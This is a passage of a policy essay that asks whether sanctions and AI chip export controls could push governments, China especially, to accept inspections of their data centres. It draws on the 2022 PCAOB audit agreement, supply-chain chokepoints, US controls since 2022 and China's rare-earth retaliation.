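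The three-year count began in December 2021, when the PCAOB found that China was blocking its inspections and named dozens of accounting firms, as Flook (2021) reported. Trading bans could begin in 2024. Congress was also considering a bill to shorten the period to two years, which would have allowed bans from 2023.

In April 2022 Chinese regulators proposed to drop a rule requiring Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection, and began to help with the PCAOB's document requests. On 12 August five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. On 26 August the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the PCAOB.

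The board had set three tests for full access (PCAOB 2022). It had to be able to choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine without consulting Chinese officials. It had to see complete working papers and keep what it needed. It also had to be able to interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and examined eight of their audits. They chose kinds of audits that China had previously refused to show them, such as those of large state-owned companies. They added some after the work had started, which made it harder to prepare only the files on a known list. The PCAOB says it received every document it asked for, on time and without redactions. According to SCMP, China had never before let audit records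 leave the mainland for inspection.

On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China, which lifted the threat of delisting from about 170 companies. SEC chair Gary Gensler pointed out that the decision restarted the three-year count but was not a judgment on the quality of the audits. The PCAOB found serious faults in seven of the eight audits covered by its first reports, published in May 2023. That November it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. According to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (Williams, 2023), the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 and 2023 audited companies that made up 99% of the market value at stake.

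The arrangement was still working in late 2026, although American officials had grown more suspicious of it. In February the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would look at whether its access was "robust". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) noted that no head of the board had done that before. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no current finding against any country.

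### Why Beijing agreed

Few cases of economic pressure allow such a clean comparison. The PCAOB had sought much the same access for more than 15 years without success. China signed an agreement 20 months after Congress attached a penalty, with no military threat and no change of leader in Beijing.

The demand was narrow, covering only the papers of a known group of auditors, and Chinese officials could see from the PCAOB's three tests what would count as full access. Nobody asked China to change its policy on Taiwan, trade or human rights to spare its companies the penalty.

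The penalty was also close to automatic. Once the count ran out, the SEC had no discretion to let the companies keep trading, so American negotiators could truthfully say that they had no power to settle for less. Pauly sees a drawback in automatic sanctions, which can be hard to lift, but Congress avoided it by letting the PCAOB end the threat by itself under the same law. The PCAOB did so within four months of the agreement. About a week later, Congress cut the count from three years to two, so China now has less time if it blocks the inspectors again.

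China also reduced *E*, the harm from exposure. Some of its most sensitive companies were leaving the American market, the first inspections took place in Hong Kong, and the Chinese regulator arranged the witnesses' appearances. Suppose *V* was 2 and *E* was 5, in the invented units of the earlier model. With *p* at 0.95 and *a* at 0.9, China would comply if delisting would cost it more than 7/0.85, or about 8.2. With the less credible threat and promise used earlier (*p* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.6), delisting would have had to cost it more than 17.5.

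The timing may have been lucky, since China's economy was weak in 2022, its technology shares had fallen sharply, and its leaders wanted to reassure investors. Many of the companies could have moved their listings to Hong Kong, so delisting would have been painful but not catastrophic. That suggests a moderate penalty can be enough when the target has little to lose by complying. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the inspectors wanted something China valued highly.

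### Inspection in exchange for chips, cloud services or customers

An AI version could copy most of this design. A government that controls the supply of AI chips would license exports only to countries that declared their large data centres, let inspectors count the chips and accepted visits to undeclared sites at short notice. Each year an inspection body would publish a yes-or-no finding on whether it had full access. If the finding was "no", new chips, spare parts and technical support would stop on a date known in advance and resume as soon as the finding changed. A country that had broken the rules would therefore have a clearer way to end the restrictions than under MIRI's drafts.

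Some of the checks already have a use in export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) sets out methods that American officials could introduce within about a year and later reuse for an international agreement. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within about 750 kilometres of the server. Inspectors could visit when the replies looked wrong. Video tours would be cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

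Avellar doubts that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has the money and technology to do much of this itself, and suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do it. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet. The methods are also better at showing where chips are than how they are being used. Avellar proposes checking a customer's stated use against public records of its business. This would expose a shell company but probably not a forbidden training run at a genuine one.

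A supplier uses up leverage when it sells chips, because a data centre can run for years on the chips it has. By comparison, a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and a listed company needs access to the stock market every day. Renting out computing power would keep the supplier in a stronger position, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once and can observe some of what the customer does. For the same reason, a country that expected to fall out with its supplier would prefer to buy chips.

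A condition on market entry would be the closest match to the audit law. A group of countries could let foreign AI companies sell to their citizens only if inspectors had access to the data centres where the companies trained their models. The group would not need to make chips, and it could apply the rule to American companies as easily as to Chinese ones. The companies would have a reason to lobby their own governments to let the inspectors in, as banks did under FATCA. Models that developers publish for anyone to download would be harder to keep out.

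The group should probably limit its ban to AI services. A ban on goods that a foreign company had designed or made with uninspected AI would fail because a customs officer cannot tell from a car or a medicine which AI system helped to design it. The ozone treaty's members gave up on restricting circuit boards for the same reason.

### Where audit papers and frontier AI differ

The audit agreement let China choose what to expose. A company that did not want foreigners reading its papers could leave the American market. This did not interfere with the PCAOB's work, because it had no duty to protect investors in companies that no longer sold shares there. AI inspections, however, are supposed to prevent withdrawal. If a government opened its commercial data centres to inspection to get chips but kept a secret one supplied from its own factories, inspectors would see only the sites that mattered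 least.

The PCAOB also had a complete list of audits to inspect, because an auditor has to register with it and sign a public report, and a hidden audit is useless to a company that wants investors. The board could therefore pick the most awkward cases and judge from eight audits whether China was cooperating. Inspectors of AI would have no such list, so they could test a government's cooperation at the sites they knew about but would have only indirect evidence about the others.

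A copied AI model could save a rival years of work, whereas stolen old audit papers are worth little. A government may also hope to gain global dominance through AI, which it could not expect from unaudited accounts. *V* and *E* would therefore both be far higher for a leading AI programme, especially one with military customers, and the moderate penalty that worked in 2022 would probably fail. The penalty is also smaller because China is not interested in the American AI chips now on offer.

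A three-year count would be much too slow. The United States could wait because a badly audited company does roughly the same harm in its third year as in its first, but a government with a secret AI project could use those three years to finish it. With a shorter deadline, the supplier would have to cut off supply after one refused visit or one missed annual finding, and it would need to be fairly sure that the refusal was not a misunderstanding.

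China accepted one-way inspection of its auditors because its companies were asking for American investors' money. It would be in a stronger position over AI to insist on equal treatment, which would mean inspections of American companies. The United States has refused such inspections before. Wasil and colleagues recount that it rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. American AI companies would object to Chinese inspectors for the same reason, and they would have more to lose.

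## What an AI embargo could cut off, and how fast it would work

An embargo puts pressure on a target only if it stops something the target can't easily make itself or buy elsewhere. Advanced AI depends on several such goods and services, called chokepoints, and the United States and its allies control most of them. But a target keeps the chips it already has, and its researchers keep finding ways to do more with them.

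### From chip design to AI models

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips with specialised software, but most own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A foundry needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits. The processor then goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The finished chips go into data centres, whose owners run their own AI models or rent out computing power over the internet.

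The table shows who supplies each link. Nvidia's share comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market report. TSMC's position comes from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the memory shares. The cloud figure is from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI computing. The last column is a judgement.

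| Link | Main suppliers | Governments with most control | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 80% of the AI chip market | United States | When the buyer next needs chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes almost all leading AI chips | Taiwan, United States | Within months |
| Lithography | ASML, which makes every EUV machine | Netherlands, United States | Years for new machines, sooner if servicing stops |
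| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (about 85%), Micron (about 15%) | South Korea, United States | When stockpiles run out |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71% of the world's AI compute | United States | The same day |
| AI models | American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind | United States, China | The same day for hosted models, never for downloaded ones |

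The United States appears in every row partly because it claims authority over foreign products made with American software or machinery. TSMC uses both, so the US government can tell it which Chinese customers to refuse.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off one customer or all of them. Goujon and colleagues recount that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its model Fable 5 for every user within days of launch, after the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown. The episode made businesses and smaller governments more interested in models they can download and run themselves, because no supplier can take those back.

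### Who could cut off whom

China has its own version of almost every link, but its versions are much weaker for chips with very fine circuits. The industry labels how fine the circuits are in nanometres. According to Goujon and colleagues, TSMC's capacity for chips below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC have at 7 nanometres. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent before 2030, because it can't buy EUV machines and China is unlikely to build its own by then.

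High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest constraint on China. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before an American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, might produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. The ban therefore looks very effective, but the stockpile delayed much of its effect by about two years.

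The largest threat that the United States and its allies have not yet carried out is to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines. SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT depend heavily on foreign machines, which wear out without spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing restricted machines in China. Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines would degrade and eventually fail, though China could respond with its own controls on minerals. The threat could still be used to coerce China, but it is becoming less effective. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment, but sales at the five largest have been shrinking by about 3% a year, while sales at their five largest Chinese rivals have grown by 36%.

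The United States would be vulnerable too if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands acted together against it. American companies design most AI chips but rely on TSMC to make them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC's chief executive has called the company's wafer supply the bottleneck in the American build-out. TSMC has begun production in the United States, but its technology and expertise remain concentrated in Taiwan.

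A fast-growing buyer loses a great deal when deliveries stop. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, the peak computing power of all the AI chips ever sold grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. If American companies' stock is growing at that rate, a year without new chips would leave them with about 38% (1/2.6) of the computing power they would otherwise have had. But they would still own most of the world's AI chips. TSMC and the Korean memory makers also need American machines, and Taiwan and South Korea need American protection, so the governments that could cut off American companies have strong reasons not to.

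China would suffer more than the United States from a general disruption in the supply of semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks. That figure covers chips of every kind across the whole economy, so it is a better measure of the harm from a broad embargo than of the effect on an AI project.

A smaller state with no chip industry looks like the easiest target. If the United States objected, such a state could neither build a large new data centre nor rent much computing power abroad. Huawei has reportedly tried to sell AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but with little success, because buyers feared losing access to American ones. An embargo could therefore keep a small state out of the race for the most advanced AI. It would do much less to stop the state from secretly running or modifying a model it had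 downloaded, because that might take few chips. Smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and 10,000 would be only 1.5% of that.

### The Cold War precedent

Western governments tried a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc. In 1949, the United States and six Western European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of military and advanced industrial goods to withhold, and any one of them could block an exception. CoCom grew to 17 members before they dissolved it in 1994.

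CoCom seems to have delayed Soviet computing considerably. IBM launched its System/360 computers in 1964, and Soviet planners decided later that decade to copy them. Soviet factories began producing the copies only in the early 1970s. In the 1980s, Western estimates usually put Soviet computers and microchips several years to a decade behind. Central planning would have caused some of this delay without any embargo, because Soviet factories had little reason to improve products that their customers had to accept. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that it used to make quieter submarine propellers.

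CoCom had no list of reforms or inspections that would have ended the embargo, so Soviet leaders could not have traded access for inspectors for computers. They admitted American missile inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but in return the United States removed missiles of its own, and the embargo stayed in force.

Western governments sometimes attached conditions to a single sale. In 1971 Britain sold two large ICL computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, under an arrangement that let Western staff check how the institute used them. The institute badly wanted the machines, so it had a direct interest in accepting such a narrow condition. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of an American computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, in protest at the trials of dissidents. The loss of one computer was never likely to change how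 the Soviet government treated its opponents. A French company supplied TASS instead, and Anatoly Shcharansky, the best known of the dissidents, stayed in prison until 1986.

### American controls on China since 2022

The American controls on China are the closest thing to an AI embargo so far. They began on 7 October 2022 with limits on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower connections to stay just within the limits. In October 2023 the bureau replaced its connection-speed test with one based on performance density, a measure of computing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to catch chips that reached China indirectly, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly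 Bigger Yard* (2023). The memory ban and further limits on equipment followed in December 2024.

President Joe Biden's last rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration dropped it without enforcing it, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chip but roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy before.

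In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* formally replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Every chip had to be tested in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can check much of this once the chips are in China.

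Beijing then held up the purchases itself, fearing that imports would weaken China's own chipmakers. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to The Standard's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. Nvidia later sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. But about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

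Chinese companies want more American chips than their government lets them have. They have ordered about 6 million of a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, worth roughly $70 billion. They expect only about 1% of them in the coming months because Nvidia can't make enough, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. The "paucity of orders" for the H200 that Scott Bessent described in November is therefore due more to Beijing's policy than to weak demand. A threat to withhold chips would worry these companies, but the Chinese government would decide whether to admit inspectors, and it has already chosen to go without many of those chips.

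Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent access abroad to advanced chips that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its controls did not cover computing power supplied as a service, since nothing crossed a border, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November reverses this by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

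An operator can't get round the limit by splitting the work among linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new licensing rules cover the United Arab Emirates as well as the five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It also reports that the bureau dropped a Biden-era control on exporting AI model weights. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

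### How far behind China is

The estimates below are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. China's total is from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which compares two calculations its writers made separately. The other figures are from Epoch AI, including the ownership figure, which is from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Measure | Estimate |
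|---|---|
| Where AI compute has gone since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% |
| Share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
| China's total compute in early 2026 | 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents |
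| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents |

By the middle estimate, smuggling accounted for about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Although the controls have leaked badly, the gap between the United States and China has widened. American companies spent about five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

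The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's advanced chip market. In the first half of 2026 it supplied 34% of the AI chips sold there and Huawei supplied 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). These are shares of the number of chips, and the average Nvidia chip does much more computing than the average Huawei chip.

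### A tight constraint, but a poor bargaining chip

Defenders of the controls argue that they deny China what it needs most, computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China's leading developers have repeatedly said that a shortage of compute keeps them from competing with American companies. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete the training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

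Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that the policy rests on an outdated idea of what limits AI. It argues that chip restrictions worked in the Cold War because computing power then depended almost entirely on hardware. Developers can now get much more from the same chips by improving their algorithms, as DeepSeek did when it released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. Smaller models are also becoming more useful, and countries may gain more from spreading AI through their economies than from owning the best system.

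Both sides can be right, because a large gap in computing power produces a much smaller gap in what AI systems can do. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute produces a lead of about 13 months. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Chinese companies recover roughly half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The remaining six or seven months fit the past year's evaluations, which Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes as consistently placing Chinese models months behind. Half a year may be very valuable to an American company, but it is a modest reward to offer the Chinese government for opening its data centres to foreigners.

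Chatham House calls US policy erratic and warns that allies can't plan around it. Washington proposed licences for almost the whole world in January 2025, scrapped them in May, allowed H200 sales in December and restricted cloud rental the following November. The criticism is stronger as a point about bargaining than about technology, because a target can't plan around the policy either. Frequent changes make both the penalties and the relief look unlikely to last, which lowers both *p* and *a* in the earlier model.

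Conditions on sales rely on the buyer's dependence, but they can also weaken it. Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives China another reason to build its own supply, and so shortens the time American companies have any influence over the country. Beijing has reportedly made some buyers of foreign chips purchase Chinese ones too, in a ratio of 70 to 30. If so, it is using imports to cover a shortage while its own factories expand, as a government would if it expected to lose those imports later.

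### Why stopping new chips does not stop AI

The target of an embargo can move the chips it already owns to its most important projects. ChinaTalk estimates that China uses only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training models and related research, less than 5% of its total. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how busy the chips are, but the share is small enough that even a large error would leave many chips to move. Even if China received no more chips, its government could multiply the computing power for one secret project several times over by reassigning chips that run chatbots and video generators or sit idle.

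MIRI's draft treaties would limit a training run to 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. About 29,000 H100s could therefore reach the limit in one day, and China has nearly a hundred times that number.

China would also keep making chips. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to the earlier total gives growth of about 1.3 times a year ((2.75 + 0.88)/2.75). This leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors, but it includes some chips that use foreign memory, which an embargo would eventually cut off. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make about 990,000 of this year's chips, each about half as powerful as an H100, and growth would fall to about 1.2 times a year.

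If a target and the leading country start with equal compute, and the target's compute grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, then after *t* years the target has (1.3/*g*)^*t* times as much compute as the leader, where *g* is the leader's yearly growth factor. The table uses three recent growth rates for the world's compute as stand-ins for the leader's. The last rate is for compute used to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, and it depends more on memory than the other two do.

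| Basis for the leader's growth | Growth per year | Target's compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 50% of the leader's | 25% |
| Average since 2022 | 3.3 times | 39% | 16% |
| Capacity for running AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 28% | 8% |

China started behind. If it now has about 14% as much compute as the United States, it would have about 3.5% as much after two years at the rates in the first row. An embargo on chips looks like a very effective way to keep China behind.

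An embargo looks much less effective as a way of keeping China's AI weak, because algorithms improve too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper for MIRI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, each chip does the work that three did a year earlier. China's effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by these gains, would grow 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 times in a year and about 15 times in two. Even if China could neither import nor make new chips, its effective compute would grow ninefold in two years. An embargo might slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since researchers need chips for experiments, but China can also read what others publish and copy from models it can reach.

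A target government that wants to win a race cares about its position relative to the leader, so an embargo that leaves it further behind each year should reduce *V*, the value it puts on developing AI without restrictions. Denial could then make coercion easier. But a sender that fears an accident or an engineered disease cares about the absolute capabilities of the target's systems, which will keep improving.

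### Slow sanctions and fast AI

The successes and undecided cases in Pape's study of sanctions lasted 14 months on average. If a target's effective compute grew by a factor of 3.9 each year, it would be about five times as large after 14 months. The next table shows the same calculation for four cases in which a government accepted some kind of inspection or safeguard under economic pressure.

| Case | Time from pressure to agreement | Growth in effective compute over the same time |
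|---|---|---|
| Canada's uranium embargo on Japan and the European Community, 1977–78 | About 12 months | 3.9 times |
| The EU's oil ban and Iran's interim nuclear deal, 2012–13 | 16 months | 6 times |
| The American audit law and China's agreement, 2020–22 | 20 months | 10 times |
| The UN's monitoring plan and Iraq's acceptance, 1991–93 | 25 months | 17 times |

Effective compute is a crude measure of risk, since an AI system trained with ten times as much is not ten times as dangerous. The calculation also uses the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress. But these sanctions cases were among the more successful ones, and inspectors would still have had to start work after the agreement. Nuclear negotiators had time to wait because Iran took years to build centrifuges, whereas an AI company can finish a training run in a few months.

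Threats have sometimes worked faster than sanctions, as with South Korea's plutonium plant and the promise Iran made in Cairo but didn't keep. An AI embargo would also have to work mostly as a threat, because cutting off new chips does little harm in the first months and most of its harm after a year or two. A government that expects to finish its AI project within the year has little reason to worry about such an embargo.

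Hosted models and rented computing power are better suited to a short deadline, but the United States has already restricted large-scale rental to Chinese companies without asking China for anything in return. It can no longer threaten to cut off that rental, though it could offer to license it again in exchange for inspections. It can still threaten to stop servicing chipmaking machines, but the machines would fail gradually and unpredictably, so this threat would be hard to match to a deadline.

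### Are governments losing the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett argues that AI may become much harder to restrain, even if all governments come to want restraint. More chips are going to more countries, smuggled chips leave no records, and methods of spreading a training run over many sites keep improving. Companies are also trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, limits on human researchers would achieve less. Each dangerous model trained also makes inspection harder, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a hidden copy can run on a few.

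Barnett classes most of these changes as difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but thinks a state's refusal to accept verification could be reversed. Sanctions might therefore persuade a government that refused inspections in 2027 to open its data centres in 2029. By then, inspectors could be looking for a few hundred chips instead of tens of thousands. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training result that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 3,300 after two years and fewer than November's limit of 750 after about three and a half. If they improve 60-fold a year, it would take only 500 after one year.

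Other evidence, however, suggests that the chokepoints are getting tighter and that the leading companies will need them more than ever to stay ahead. The five largest American cloud companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, using Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 60% a year between 2022 and 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's by next year, compared with about seven times now.

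But Barnett's argument is mainly about states that want to build something dangerous in secret, and they don't have to be in the lead to do that. A growing American share of the total is little comfort if the number of chips elsewhere is also growing and each chip can do more. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and so recommends acting early, by tracking existing chips and keeping chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept verification. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20, so the time left could be several years or less than one. Most of the sanctions that eventually won some access took more than a year to do so, but no more than several.

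## Retaliation, harm to civilians and the risk of war

If an embargo takes a year or more to work, the target has time to retaliate. Retaliation can succeed even if it does less damage than the embargo, as long as it makes the sender's government give up first or decide not to start. Iran has attacked shipping during the 2026 blockade, but a target with a large economy can retaliate without using force, as China did against the United States in 2025.

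### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use some of them in the strong permanent magnets inside electric cars, factory robots, missiles and hard drives. China mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and officials approved licences slowly. In May China exported about three quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Carmakers, which keep small stocks of parts, were among the first to run short. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan, and several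 European parts makers shut production lines.

The United States made concessions within weeks. In May it cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, while China cut its own and promised to ease its controls. Washington then accused China of holding back licences, and stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. It lifted those bans in early July, after China agreed to approve more licences. That month it also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China, a decision that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal over magnets. The tariffs were also hurting American importers, so pressure over magnets wasn't the only reason for Washington's concessions, but it did bring chip controls into the negotiations.

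The same thing happened again in the autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with much wider controls, which covered five more rare earths. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that they also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The controls applied to foreign products with as little as 0.1% Chinese content, according to Realtid's *Glädjebesked för EU*. Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. The United States reduced its tariffs and suspended the subsidiaries rule, and China suspended the October controls for a year. China kept the April controls,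 as Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) noted.

The table shows where China's main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Chinese measure | What preceded it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, December 2024 | Wider American chip controls | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
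| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | Trump's tariffs | In force |
| Wider rare-earth, diamond and battery controls, October 2025 | The American subsidiaries rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for some robots, their parts and software | New American limits on rented computing power | Due to start on 29 December 2026 |

Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives the dates for the 2024 ban, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) gives those for robots. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the truce expires less than four weeks later. The US government has announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

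China still exports fewer magnets to the United States than before the dispute. It shipped an average of 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 586 tonnes a month from 2022 to 2024, according to The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026).

China threatened countermeasures in November over the new limits on rented computing power, but a week later it extended its suspension of the 2024 ban. A Chinese scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further. An analyst told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the MATCH Act, the bill aimed at servicing of China's chipmaking machines, would probably be a red line.

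### Who would feel it first

A magnet shortage can stop a car factory within weeks, while a ban on new AI chips does most of its harm after a year or two. A government that imposed a chip embargo on China might therefore face the worst of the retaliation before the embargo had much effect. In the earlier model, the prospect of retaliation lowers *p*, the chance that the sender keeps its sanctions in place. Suppose *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while *a*, the chance of relief, stays at 0.6. Complying then reduces the target's risk of sanctions by only 10 percentage points, so the sanctions would have to cost it ten times *V* + *E*, rather than 2.5 times, to make complying worthwhile.

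China can also choose which countries to hurt. Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024), in *Retaliation and resistance*, expect it to restrict goods such as rare earths, drug ingredients and graphite, where it can do more harm than it suffers, rather than match sanctions one for one. They also expect it to try to divide the G7. China now seems to be trying something similar in Europe. Realtid reports that Beijing is willing to keep licensing rare earths for European buyers even if its truce with the United States lapses, and that in return it wants the EU's support for imports of certain goods with both civilian and military uses.

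Retaliation also harms China. Wright and colleagues estimate that nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on final demand from the G7. Withholding minerals does China much less harm than a general trade war, but it gives other countries a reason to build mines and refineries. These will take years to build and would not be ready in time for an AI embargo imposed in 2027.

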